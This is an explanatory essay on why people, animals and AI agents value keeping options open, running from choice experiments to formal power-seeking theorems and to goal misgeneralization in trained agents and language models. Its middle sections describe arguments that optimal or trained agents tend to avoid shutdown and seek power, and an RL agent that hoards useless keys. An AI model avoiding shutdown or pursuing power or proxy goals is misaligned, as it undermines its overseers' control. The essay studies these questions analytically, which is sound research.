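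By the same calculation, a freely chosen character that wins only 20% of the time would settle at a learned value of 0.33, so people should overrate bad characters too. But Cockburn and colleagues found a preference only for the three characters that won more often than they lost. Players soon learn to avoid a bad character when they can, which would leave few good surprises to enlarge. The researchers' full model, which also has separate brain pathways for promoting and suppressing actions, reproduces the pattern.

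They see the bias as a side effect of a useful mechanism. Dopamine spreads widely through the striatum, but the brain should strengthen only the connections that produced the successful action. In their model, the circuit that releases an action also amplifies any dopamine signal that follows, so the reward has most effect on the connections that led to it.

The evidence for this mechanism is less direct than the evidence for the bias. The preference differed between players with different versions of a gene that affects how striatal cells respond to dopamine. One group's preference was strongest for the characters that won 80% of the time, and the other's for those that won 60%. Niv and colleagues accept that this links the preference to learning in the striatum, but point out that it does not show how free choice strengthens that learning. People may simply be more attentive when they have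 to earn a reward than when they follow an instruction.

In *Cost-benefit trade-offs in decision-making and learning*, Sidarus, Palminteri and Chambon (2019) found that people learned faster from free choices than from instructed ones. Faster learning alone cannot explain a taste for choosing, however. If good and bad outcomes both change an option's estimated value twice as much, the estimate still settles around the true value, with no lasting bias. The account therefore requires people to learn at different rates from successes and failures.

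### The higher of two guesses

People could also come to overvalue choice without treating their own successes differently. Many computer models of learning use a rule called Q-learning, which values a choice by the best option it contains:

new Q(choice) = Q(choice) + α × [r + max(Q(A), Q(B)) − Q(choice)].

This is sensible when the learner knows what A and B are worth, because she will take the better one. But if she has only rough estimates, she tends to overvalue the choice. Suppose A and B are both worth 0.5, and she is equally likely to estimate each at 0.4 or 0.6, independently of the other. At least one of her estimates will be 0.6 three times in four, so the higher one averages 0.55. Her single estimate of a forced option with the same true value averages 0.5. The choice therefore looks 10% better, although it brings her nothing extra.

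The arithmetic is the same as for option value, but here the differences between A and B come from errors in her estimates. The overestimate grows with the number of options. With three options each worth 0.5, the highest estimate averages 0.575, which would fit the macaques' preference for larger sets of good alternatives.

This maximization bias disappears when one option is clearly better. If A is worth 0.75 and B is worth 0.25, errors of 0.1 cannot make B look better than A, so the higher estimate is always A's and averages 0.75. The bias also shrinks as a learner averages over more experience, though it persists if she keeps giving extra weight to her latest results. An experiment with clearly different and well-learned options should therefore remove it.

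### Preferring choice when rewards are certain

Munuera and colleagues ran such an experiment in Paris. In each trial, people first picked a symbol for the free side or the forced side. On the free side they then chose between two abstract pictures, and on the forced side they had to take the picture the computer selected. Some pictures led to a large green euro sign, which counted as a reward. Before choosing between the sides, people practised both equally often to learn what reward each picture led to.

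In the first of three experiments, with 58 people, the better free picture always paid as often as the forced one.

| Forced picture and better free picture | Worse free picture | Trials on which people took the free side |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 65% |
| 75% | 25% | 62% |
| 100% | 0% | 66% |

In the bottom row, the forced side always gave the reward. The free side could at best match this, and a mistake there earned nothing. People made a few mistakes, earning rewards on 98.9% of free trials, but they still took the free side about two thirds of the time.

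Maximization bias can't explain this, because after practice nobody could confuse a picture that always gave a reward with one that never did. The result also counts against the idea that people grow fonder of an item after struggling to choose it, since this choice involved no struggle. Curiosity is also an unlikely explanation, because there was nothing left to find out. With rewards at 75% or 100%, people's preference for the free side stayed steady throughout the test.

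In its simple form, the account based on extra credit also does poorly here. When a reward is certain, the learner soon expects it, so there are no more good surprises to enlarge. With a learning rate of 0.1 that doubles after a free success, and all values starting at zero, the free picture would be worth 0.995 after the 24 practice trials on each side, and the forced one 0.92. People took the forced side about 16 times during the test, which would have cut this gap to less than 0.02. A slower learner would keep the gap for longer, and Munuera and colleagues caution that models with unequal learning rates are often hard to tell apart from the one they prefer.

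The preferred model adds a fixed bonus, ρ, to whatever reward, r, a person gets on the free side, so that she learns from r + ρ instead of r. The bonus represents what choosing is worth to her. The best model included it for 33 of the 41 people who preferred the free side overall. The bonus model also fitted better than one in which people just leaned toward the free symbol, which suggests that rewards seemed larger when people had chosen them. But the bonus only describes the preference and doesn't explain its origin. People could have learned it from years of useful choices or been born with it.

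The second experiment measured how much reward people would give up to keep a choice. As the forced side gave rewards more often, while the better free picture stayed at 75%, the share of free trials among 36 people fell from 68% to 49% and then to 39%. Munuera and colleagues estimate that the average person would have been indifferent between the two sides when the forced side gave a reward 88% of the time. At that point, choosing the free side would mean giving up 13 rewards in every 100 trials, so the forced side had to give rewards 17% more often to be equally attractive.

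People knew fairly well what they were giving up. When asked to estimate the odds, they put the better free picture at between 70% and 73%, slightly below the true odds. However, their estimates for forced pictures rose only about three quarters as fast as the true odds. The 13-point gap may have felt more like 10 points, so part of the apparent premium comes from underrating the forced pictures.

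A weakness of the experiment is that the euro signs were not worth a fixed amount of money. People received 30 euros for taking part and expected another 10 if they did everything correctly. Most reported caring about this, but losing a green euro sign did not reduce their pay. Munuera and colleagues expect that paying people directly for each reward could weaken the preference, and might abolish it for most people in the certain-reward condition. People also gave up money to decide in the control-premium experiments, which used real payments, but those tasks did not separate practice from testing in this way.

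### People who dwell on the worst option

The flat average in the first experiment concealed two opposite patterns. As the difference between the two free pictures grew, some people became keener on the free side and others went off it. To describe the second group, Munuera and colleagues used a model that gives some weight to the worst option as well as the best:

value of free side = β × better picture + (1 − β) × worse picture + ρ.

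When β is 1, the person thinks only about the picture she will take, but at lower values she behaves as if she might end up with the other one. The next table uses a β of 0.8 and a choice bonus of 0.1.

| Better free picture | Worse free picture | Value of free side | Value of forced side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

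This person's enjoyment of choosing is the same in every row. She seeks choice when it is harmless, has no preference in the middle case, and avoids choice when a mistake would make her lose a guaranteed reward. An experimenter who tested only the last case would conclude that she disliked choosing.

The model with some weight on the worse picture fitted 16 of the 58 people best, and for 14 of them the best version also included a bonus for choosing. The 16 avoided the free side in the riskiest condition, although they seldom or never took the losing picture. The pigeons that preferred a certain reward alone to a choice between it and a riskier one behaved similarly. The exact number of pessimists is uncertain because Munuera and colleagues compared 48 models for each person, but the two groups' opposite trends were statistically clear.

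### How much does a choice control?

A free choice between two buttons that do the same thing gives a person no control over what happens. If people value control, they should care whether their options lead to different results. Mistry and Liljeholm (2016), in *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control*, propose measuring control by how much the likely results of one action differ from those of another.

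Imagine a room with two slot machines that pay out coloured tokens. One gives blue 70% of the time and green 30%. The other gives red 70% of the time and green 30%. Call these sets of probabilities P₁ and P₂, and their average P*. The instrumental divergence of the room, summed over every colour o, is

½ Σ P₁(o) log₂[P₁(o)/P*(o)] + ½ Σ P₂(o) log₂[P₂(o)/P*(o)].

On average the machines give blue 35% of the time, green 30% and red 35%. Green adds nothing to the sum, because both machines give it equally often. Blue and red each add ½ × 0.7 × log₂ 2, or 0.35, so the divergence is 0.7 bits. A perfectly reliable switch between two results provides one bit of control. A room with two identical machines has a divergence of zero, however many colours they give.

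Mistry and Liljeholm asked 24 students to choose between such rooms for imaginary money. When both rooms paid the same on average, students preferred the one with different machines. They showed no clear preference when the room with identical machines paid $2.30 a play and the other averaged $1.95, so they seem to have been willing to give up 15% of the payout for control.

But the $1.95 is the average of a machine worth $2.30 and a machine worth $1.60. A student who always played the better machine gave up nothing by entering that room. The colours' values also sometimes changed after students had committed to a room. If a change left the identical machines worth $1.60 each, a student with different machines could still earn $2.30. The room with control therefore had ordinary option value, so it made sense for students to prefer it.

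In a second experiment, Mistry and Liljeholm had a computer play in some rooms, switching between the machines, so the player there still saw a variety of colours but had no control over them. Ly and colleagues report that the preference for free choice was stronger when the machines differed more, so people were not just seeking variety.

In *Substance use and the value of control*, Giovanni and Liljeholm (2026) used a similar task, with real payments, to study 133 people who had used stimulants, opioids, sedatives or alcohol. People who had stopped for at least three months preferred rooms where they could choose between machines with different results, but people who had used a drug within the past month did not show this preference. The difference was clearest for stimulants such as cocaine and amphetamine, which act directly on the cells that release dopamine. Both groups were about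 equally good at earning money once they were in a controllable room, so current users could use control when they had it.

Giovanni and Liljeholm acknowledge that the causal link could go in either direction, because people who value control may find it easier to give up drugs. They also relied on self-reported drug use, and many participants had used several substances. Their estimate of how much each person valued control averaged 0.35 among former stimulant users and 0.19 among current ones, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

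Current users' lack of a preference for controllable rooms may reflect less planning for change rather than less enjoyment of control. The researchers told players that the colours' values would change unpredictably and asked them to pick the rooms that would let them earn the most. They had secretly arranged the values so that control would not bring in more money on average, but players could not know this in advance, so choosing a controllable room was the right decision given what they knew.

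### Counting possible futures

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv had proposed a more general measure in 2005, in *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*. Empowerment is a measure of how many distinguishable future states an agent can reliably bring about. For an agent in state s that takes a series of actions A and ends up in state S′, it is

empowerment(s) = max I(A; S′),

where the maximum is over all the ways of mixing the available actions. I(A; S′) is the mutual information between actions and results: the number of bits that someone who saw only the final state would learn about what the agent had done. If every action has a certain result, empowerment is simply the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach.

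A walker stands on a five-by-five grid. On each move she can go one square up, down, left or right, or stay where she is.

| Starting square | Squares she can reach in two moves | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Middle of an edge | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| Corner | 6 | 2.58 bits |

A walker who wants empowerment will head for the centre, even if there is nothing there. If a fault makes her move at random, she may still end up on any of these squares, but her empowerment is zero because her decisions don't affect where she goes.

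Instrumental divergence, which is closely related to empowerment, is the mutual information between two actions and their results when a person takes each action half the time. In the room with different slot machines, an even mix also maximizes the mutual information, so empowerment over one play is also 0.7 bits. Neither measure depends on whether the results are good. A pigeon that cares about empowerment might want Catania's slow yellow key, because the key would let it cause one more distinguishable event.

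Munuera and colleagues' third experiment can be used to test whether people value this kind of control. All the pictures paid 75% of the time, and on the forced side the computer picked between two of them at random. In some blocks of trials, the computer swapped the picture a person had just selected for the other one 15% or 30% of the time on both sides. The researchers told people that the computers were working properly.

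Without swaps, the free side gives one bit of control over which picture appears. With 15% of selections swapped, it gives 0.39 bits, and with 30%, 0.12 bits. People's preference for the free side started at 69% and fell by 2.4 and 5.4 percentage points respectively, too little to distinguish from chance. It should have dropped sharply if they chose the free side for this control. When swaps were common, people became less likely to return to the free side after a forced trial, but after a free choice they chose it again as often as before.

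After an ordinary free trial, people tended to repeat a choice that had brought a reward and were more likely to change one that had not. After a swap, they mostly repeated their choice whether or not it had brought a reward. Munuera and colleagues suggest that participants were trying to keep a sense of control. Participants may also have reasoned that they could learn nothing about their choice from a result they had not caused.

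The small drop suggests that the act of deciding mattered more to participants than control over the result. But the results were only pictures, all equally good, and people might mind a swap much more if they liked some options better than others. The screen also showed participants which picture they had selected before the swap, so they could always see that the computer had registered their decision.

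### Making things that make more things

Empowerment predicts behavior better in a richer setting. In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (2023), Brändle, Stocks, Tenenbaum and colleagues analysed data from 29,493 players of *Little Alchemy 2*. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine them in pairs to create new objects, which they can combine in turn. The game has 720 objects to find, and most combinations produce nothing.

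Brändle and colleagues found that players favoured combinations that were likely to produce something, and also those whose products were likely to be useful for making many further objects. Wanting the next attempt to succeed would not explain the second preference. Players could guess, for example, that a human being would combine with more things than a puddle would. The preference disappeared in a version of the game without recognizable objects, which removed such clues. Players must therefore have used their knowledge of the world to judge what an object would make possible, since they could not see this on the screen.

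Brändle and colleagues interpret this as an intrinsic motivation to gain empowerment. The interpretation is natural because the game pays no money, but the game does give players a goal. Someone who wants to discover as many objects as possible has good reason to make versatile ones first. To separate the two motives, experimenters would have to check whether players still make a versatile object on their last move, when they can no longer use it. Shin and Ariely's experiment comes closer to this test, because its players were still switching doors in their last ten clicks.

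### Where the bonus comes from

The best evidence that choice has intrinsic value is therefore that people preferred the free side when rewards were certain. Practice had left them no reason to explore, and choosing could only bring the same reward or a mistake. They also showed the preference from the start of the test, before they could have learned it from their own decisions between the two sides, so they must have had it before the experiment.

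A preference that appears immediately and survives 48 trials could still be learned rather than innate. The participants were adults between 18 and 45, who had decades of experience with choices that were mostly worth having. Ly and colleagues describe evidence that such early experience matters, at least in monkeys. Young monkeys that could control when they received treats later coped more actively with stress. Others that received treats regardless of what they did became more anxious and explored less in new places. These experiments measured confidence rather than a liking for choice, but they show that an animal can apply what it learns about control in one situation to quite different ones.

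The slow start of Perdue's monkeys also fits a learned habit, while the pigeons' interest in a key they hardly used fits an inherited preference better. Both explanations could be true, since animals could inherit a mild attraction to choice that useful choices then strengthen.

Experimenters could distinguish an inherited preference for choice from a learned one by studying learners whose whole history of rewards is known. An inherited preference should appear even in young animals that have never gained anything by choosing, while a learned one should appear only after choosing has led to rewards. Researchers can control this history more completely in artificial agents, which may learn to pursue open options as a proxy goal because open options were associated with reward in training.

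## From 2019: when training produces agents that keep options open

An artificial agent is a program that acts in an environment, such as a maze or a video game. In reinforcement learning, researchers give the agent a numerical reward for its actions, and a training procedure gradually adjusts the agent to get more reward.

The prediction that such agents will keep options open can mean two things. The first is that open options are useful for most goals, so an agent that pursues almost any goal well will tend to keep them. The second is that an agent trained where options were useful will come to value them for themselves, and will continue to give up reward for them after they stop being useful. The agent gives up more than the options are worth only in the second case. Most of the mathematics concerns the first claim, while the experiments mainly concern the second.

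### One exit or three

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) contains the best-known results on the first claim. A small decision tree illustrates the main idea. An agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to a single room, W, and the right path leads to a hall with three rooms, X, Y and Z. Once the agent enters a room, it stays there for good. Its goal gives each room a value, and it goes to the room with the highest value. If each room is equally likely to be the best, the agent goes right three times in four.

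Turner and colleagues reach this kind of conclusion without assuming that all goals are equally likely. They take any set of values and shuffle them among the rooms. Four different values can go into four rooms in 24 ways. W gets the highest value in 6 of these, and a room on the right gets it in the other 18. Swapping the values of W and X turns every goal that favors W into one that favors the right. In their terms, going right "tends to be optimal" if, whatever the starting values, at least as many shuffles favor going right as going left.

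They define power similarly, as what an agent could get from a given position if it acted perfectly, averaged over many goals. Suppose each room's value is a random number between 0 and 1. The left path is then worth 0.50 on average and the right path 0.75, because the highest of three such numbers averages 0.75. This is the same calculation as for option value, with unknown goals in place of unknown payoffs.

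However, the agent at the fork knows its goal, walks straight to the best room, and has no use for the other two. Only an observer who does not know the goal is uncertain about which way the agent will go. Three in four is good odds for that observer's bet, but it is not evidence that the agent likes having three rooms.

Turner and colleagues apply the result to shutdown. A switched-off agent usually stays off, so being off is like room W. In Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost ends up in a single "game over" state, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of long-run outcomes. The best policy under most reward functions therefore avoids the ghosts, even if the rewards are nothing like the game's usual score.

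### What the count assumes

The proofs cover agents that act optimally in environments with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. They require forks where one branch contains a copy of everything the other offers. The results about shutdown also assume that the agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future.

That last assumption matters because a one-time loss of reward disappears from an average over an unlimited future. The shutdown results therefore can't show how much reward an agent would give up to have more options. The tree can show this if going right reduces the agent's reward. With random room values between 0 and 1, the share of goals that still favor going right falls quickly as that loss grows.

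| Toll for going right | Goals that favor going right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.10 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.50 | 27% |

A toll of 0.25, which is the difference in average value between the two paths, is enough to remove the tendency altogether.

Even when options are free, keeping more of them open can take an agent on a longer route. In another of Turner and colleagues' examples, one move leads to a position from which the agent can reach all three end states, and another leads to a position from which it can reach only two. The first position has more power (3/4 against 2/3), but moving there is optimal for only one goal in three, because the agent needs it only if the third end state is the best one.

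An option is also worth little to an agent that can't find it. Turner and colleagues describe a fork with two end states on one side and three on the other, but two of those three can each be reached only by one particular action out of an astronomically large number. A perfect agent has more power on the side with three, but an agent that learns by trial and error would almost certainly never find the two hidden end states, so it has more power on the side with two.

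The count also depends on how someone divides the map into rooms. If room W were ten rooms that differ only in their wallpaper, the same reasoning would imply that 10 goals in 13 favor the left. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises this objection with an imagined place called Dreamland. Instead of a single shutdown state, the agent can enter a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which it can never leave. If the network is large enough, most shuffles favor going there. That seems absurd, since a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same. If so, the number of states was a poor guide to shutdown as well. The proofs still hold, but the objection weakens the step from them to a forecast, because real goals usually give similar values to similar states, and shuffling ignores this.

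### Desires drawn at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to examine the first claim. He imagines an agent with randomly selected desires and asks which choices it would lean toward just by being rational. He is testing a list of means, including self-preservation, self-improvement and acquiring resources, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought would serve almost any end. Gallow finds that the agent would be biased toward choices that leave less to chance, choices that keep its present desires, and choices that give it more choices later. He finds no bias toward the other items on Bostrom's list.

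A simple example reproduces the bias against chance. An agent can choose either of two certain outcomes or a coin toss between two others, and it gives each of the four outcomes a random value between 0 and 1. The coin toss is worth the average of two of these values, which is seldom very high. It is therefore the best choice about 29% of the time, compared with 33% if all three choices were equally likely to be best.

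The bias against leaving things to chance can work against the bias toward more choices. Discussing a draft of the paper *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow explains that an early move that leaves more choices open is part of more plans, so a random goal is more likely to favor one of them. But those plans also leave more to chance, which makes a random goal less likely to favor them. He says he has no idea which bias will be stronger in a given decision.

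Gallow concludes that these biases at best weakly support the idea that superintelligent machines would bring about a catastrophe. Thorstad, drawing on Gallow, points out that taking power away from people might even reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer others to interact with. He adds that a goal can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it above everything else. Money would help Thorstad with many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. A bias toward more options, like the pigeons' slight preference for a second key, shows what an agent tends to choose when little else is at stake.

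*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accepts that power is useful for many goals but finds that this has limited predictive value. It argues that the prediction that agents will pursue power becomes more reliable when they have a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. In the tree, this would be like making the right-hand rooms so much better that hardly any goal could favor W.

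### The goals that training leaves

Designers don't choose an agent's training goal at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledged from the start that designers try to specify good rewards, and that trained agents rarely act perfectly. In a footnote to a later version of their paper, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*, they add that the theory assumes the reward function reasonably describes the trained agent's goals. That assumption is roughly true for a chess program rewarded only for winning, but not for some other agents.

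Turner has since gone much further, and now considers both of his papers on the subject to be irrelevant counting arguments. He objects that training does not pick at random from all the functions that fit the data. Far more of those functions fail on new examples than succeed, so a simple count would predict that networks never learn anything general, but they often do.

In the second of those papers, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) tried to do without perfect agents. They showed that the tendency needs only a decision-maker that is "retargetable", meaning that changing its goal can change its choice. An agent that enters a random room one time in five still qualifies, because moving the highest value from W to X makes it more likely to go right. The result covers a much wider range of agents, but it still applies to most settings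 of the goal and gives little information about which setting training will produce.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023) address that question in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They consider only "training-compatible" goals, meaning those for which the agent's behavior in training was optimal. They then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. If the agent never encountered any of the new states in training, its training behavior remains optimal when the values of those states are shuffled, so the shuffled goals are also training-compatible.

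Their argument runs as follows, with numbers added:

1. Shutting down pays its reward once, while an agent can stay in a room and collect the room's reward at every step. If rewards lose 10% of their value with each step of delay, a room that pays 1 per step is worth 10.
2. Suppose a goal gives shutdown 50 and three rooms 3, 2 and 1 per step. Shutdown yields 50 and the best room yields 30, so the agent shuts down.
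3. Swap the values of shutdown and the worst room. That room now yields 500 and shutdown yields 1, so the agent carries on.
4. Each of the three rooms allows such a swap. For every goal that favors shutdown, there are therefore at least three that don't.

With n rooms of this kind, at least n/(n + 1) of the shuffled goals avoid shutdown. As the agent gives more weight to the future, more rooms qualify and the share rises.

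Krakovna and Kramar list the proof's assumptions. The agent must have learned a goal, training must pick that goal at random from the compatible ones, no reward may be negative, and the agent must care enough about the future. The new situation must also be cut off from every state the agent saw in training. The random choice of goal is the hardest assumption to accept. An agent that has learned to like coins will probably like a coin in a new level too, but this assumption treats a new coin and a new brick as interchangeable. Their result shows that training alone need not remove the tendency to keep options open, but it is much weaker evidence that a particular trained agent will have that tendency.

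Even if every assumption held, these agents would keep options open only as a means to an end. We have to look at experiments to find an agent that keeps collecting options it can't use.

### Keys without chests

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to collect keys and open chests in a maze. The agent picks up keys and opens chests by touching them, and opening a chest uses up one key. It earns a reward for each chest it opens and nothing for keys.

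In training, the levels had twice as many chests as keys. In a level with four keys and eight chests, every key could open a chest, and an agent that found all the keys would soon find chests to use them on. The researchers then tested the agent on levels with twice as many keys as chests. In a level with eight keys and four chests, half of the keys were useless.

The agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it headed for the pictures of keys in its own inventory, in the top right corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the game trying to reach them while a chest stayed shut. Langosco and colleagues say it learned to collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests. They call this goal misgeneralization, which means the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They suggest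 the agent may have learned this proxy goal because keys gave it more frequent signs of progress than chests did.

A key gives the agent the option to open a chest, so a key with no chest left to open has no option value, but fetching it still takes time. In this experiment, rewards lost 0.1% of their value per step, so a 50-step detour for a spare key would reduce the value of a chest opened afterwards by about 5%. By the definition used for people and pigeons, the agent gave up more than the option was worth. It lost that 5%, or the chest's full value if the game ended before the agent could open it.

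It is less clear that the agent valued options. It already had the keys shown in its inventory, so reaching their pictures could not have let it open anything more. An agent that valued being able to open chests should have ignored the pictures. Its behavior looks more like an attraction to anything shaped like a key, which had led it to useful options while keys were scarce.

Another game in the same study, CoinRun, shows how hard it is to infer what an agent values from what it does. The agent had to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right whether or not the coin was there. The agent had two parts, a critic that estimated how good a situation was and an actor that picked the moves. The critic rated positions just before the end wall most highly. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran straight through it in all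 114 trials in which it got that far, so its moves alone would have misled an observer about the critic's estimates.

### How many useless keys does it take?

More varied training often corrects such errors. Langosco and colleagues found that the CoinRun agent did much better when 2% of its training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun result and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went for coins anywhere in the level.

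The preference for keys was harder to train away. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the game with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary training levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in test levels. An agent can open at most three chests in either kind of level, so fewer chances to earn reward can't explain a lower score on the test levels. The researchers mixed test-like levels into training, in proportions from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. With standard training, the agent kept overvaluing keys until about 10% of its training levels had more keys than chests.

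They also proved why rare exceptions may not be enough. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and keys are useless in 1% of the training levels. Even an agent that scores 0 in those levels loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops once the agent is within 0.01 of the best possible average, the habit may remain. This proves only that the habit can survive training, which it did in the experiment.

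Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to make the exceptions more common in training with an alternative method that favors levels with high regret, meaning a large gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. When the researchers calculated the best possible score for each level exactly, the most flexible version of this method was very robust, even when surplus keys appeared in only 1 training level in 100,000.

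In practice, trainers seldom know the best possible score. When the method instead used the agent's highest score so far on each level, it did worse in the key game than standard training. An agent that hoards keys seldom does well in a level with few chests, so its highest score there is low and it seems to lose little by hoarding. A person who has always kept every option open might have the same difficulty, because she has never seen what she could have earned otherwise.

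Thorstad doubts that the lesson extends far beyond simple agents. He argues that systems trained on a broader range of situations have fewer ways to learn the wrong goal, as the results with mixed levels suggest. However, the benefit comes from the mix of situations rather than the amount of training. Langosco and colleagues trained their agent on 100,000 different mazes, but all of them had too few keys.

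### Agents rewarded for having options

Designers can also reward an agent directly for empowerment, meaning how many different futures it can bring about, rather than relying on it to learn to keep useful options. The agent then seeks options for their own sake, and more experience will not remove this preference because the reward continues.

When keeping options open reduces task reward, such an agent's behaviour depends on how heavily its designer weights empowerment relative to that reward. Looking two moves ahead, the walker on the five-by-five grid had 3.70 bits of empowerment in the centre and 2.58 in a corner. If a task gives her 1 point for each step she spends in the corner, and each bit is worth λ points per step, she gets 1 + 2.58λ points per step in the corner and 3.70λ in the centre.

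| Points per bit (λ) | Task pays | Corner | Centre | Where she stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | corner |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.29 | 1.85 | corner |
| 1 | 1 | 3.58 | 3.70 | centre |
| 1 | 2 | 4.58 | 3.70 | corner |

In the third row, the agent gives up all of the task's reward to stay where it could reach many places, and then goes to none of them. This is a pure loss in task reward, but it is the right decision under the rewards the designer actually gave the agent. When the task's reward doubles, the agent goes to the corner to work.

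The number of moves she looks ahead also matters. If the designer counts only the squares she can reach in one move, the centre offers 2.32 bits and the corner 1.58, a smaller advantage. When the task's reward is 1, she would then stay in the centre only if each bit were worth more than about 1.36 points, compared with 0.90 before. Turner and colleagues object to empowerment partly because it depends on the number of moves. In one of their examples, it keeps changing depending on whether that number is odd or even. They prefer their own measure of power, which also accounts for what an agent can collect along the way.

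An agent can also try to raise or lower someone else's empowerment. Turner and colleagues cite work with game-playing agents in which minimizing a human player's empowerment produced hostile behavior and maximizing it produced helpful behavior. An agent that maximizes the player's empowerment works to keep the player's options open, whether or not the player has any use for them.

### When the habit becomes wasteful

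The experiments with keys and chests suggest three conditions under which an agent will waste reward on options it was never rewarded for having. First, holding the option must be correlated with reward during training, as it was when every key opened a chest. Second, the habit of holding it must lose the agent little reward during training, or training would remove the habit. Third, after training, either the option must stop being useful or holding it must lose the agent more reward.

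The second condition can be put as a rough inequality, adapted from Abdel Sadek and colleagues' proof. Let α be the share of training situations in which the option is useless, c what the agent loses by keeping it in one of them, and ε the average loss that training leaves uncorrected. The habit can survive if

α × c ≤ ε.

Suppose ε is 0.001, on the same scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Option is useless in | Loss each time | Average loss |
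|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1% of cases | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| Later, with the same price | 90% of cases | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Later, with a higher price | 90% of cases | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Langosco and colleagues' agent was in the second of these settings. A key took about as much effort to fetch as before, but half of the keys no longer opened anything. The habit could also become wasteful just because fetching a key took more effort, even if the option kept some of its value. If a key opens a chest one time in ten, it is worth fetching when the effort equals a twentieth of the chest's value, but not when it equals half.

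The agent must also have stopped learning, or be learning too slowly to adapt. The researchers did not train the key agent further on the test levels. If they had, hoarding would have started to reduce its reward, and the habit should have faded, as a conditioned preference does once the cue stops predicting reward.

While the habit lasts, it may respond quite differently from a built-in preference when options become harder to keep open. The empowerment agent weighs options against the task at every step, so it keeps fewer open when doing so interferes more with the task. The key agent had never encountered a level where a key wasn't worth fetching, so it had no chance to learn when to leave one behind.

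## 2023–2026: language models, and how far the animal evidence carries over

The agent that hoarded keys had learned only from rewards in a maze. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of human writing. Its developers then train it further, often by rewarding good answers and completed tasks. It could therefore learn to keep options open from that writing, from its own rewards, or from both.

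As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a study of current language models playing a door game. The closest evidence comes from bandit tasks, from experiments in which a model is told it may choose, and from counts of what models collect beyond what a task requires. Newer models have since surpassed most of those tested.

### Slot machines for language models

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) compares people with three language models on a bandit task with two equally good options, X and Y. People divided their choices about evenly. The models nearly always started with X and kept choosing it because it sometimes gave a reward. At their least random settings, they switched after only 3% to 9% of losses. When one option was clearly better, they chose it at least 95% of the time and seldom rechecked the other.

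A player like this would have earned nearly the maximum in Shin and Ariely's first game, where staying in one room paid best, but it would also stay with one option when another was worth keeping available.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, tested that situation with six models and 31 people, using four options whose payoffs drifted over 300 rounds. They fitted an equation in which an option's appeal is its expected payoff plus φ times the player's uncertainty about it. A player with a positive φ tends to return to neglected options, while one with a negative φ tends to avoid them. φ was positive for people but negative for Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, even when the researchers asked the models to think aloud. Models with built-in reasoning did better but still explored less effectively than people. In a simpler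 task with two options and fixed payoffs, reasoning raised some models to the human level or above.

In the drifting task, models neglected spare options that were worth checking, whereas people in the door game kept worthless ones available. The two findings are compatible because no option could disappear in the bandit tasks, and the threat of disappearance caused most of the extra switching in people.

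Wording also affects how much models explore. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) found that models often settled early on an inferior option when they weren't explicitly told to explore. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, found that models explored less when the options had informative names, and much more when payoffs were negative than when they were equivalent but positive. People also explore more when they face losses, but Austin and colleagues link the models' behavior to how rewards usually appear in training text, which needn't involve any dislike of losing.

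### Telling a model that it may choose

Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, had an early Claude model choose between imaginary slot machines. On half the visits in some blocks, the prompt instead reported what someone else had played and won. The researchers estimated how strongly each result changed the model's later choices. After its own choices, Claude behaved as if it moved its estimate of a machine 35% of the way toward a better-than-expected result, but only 8% of the way toward a worse one. It learned equally from better and worse results when the other player had chosen.

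This resembles the extra credit that Cockburn's players gave to their own successes. With these learning rates, the model's estimated win rate for a machine that wins half the time would eventually reach about 81%, provided the model had always picked that machine itself. A model that learned this way might come to prefer situations where it chooses. But Schubert and colleagues never let Claude pick between choosing and not choosing, so they did not measure such a preference. The two kinds of visit also differed in that the other player's winnings didn't count toward Claude's total.

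Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then rate him. In some of the 900 runs, they told the model it could freely choose which essay to write, but hinted that one position would be more useful. In others, they assigned the position. The ratings moved toward the essay's position in both cases, but the gap between ratings after positive and negative essays was 4.2 standard deviations with a choice and 3.2 without. According to Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025), replications with essays about Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah el-Sisi confirmed the result.

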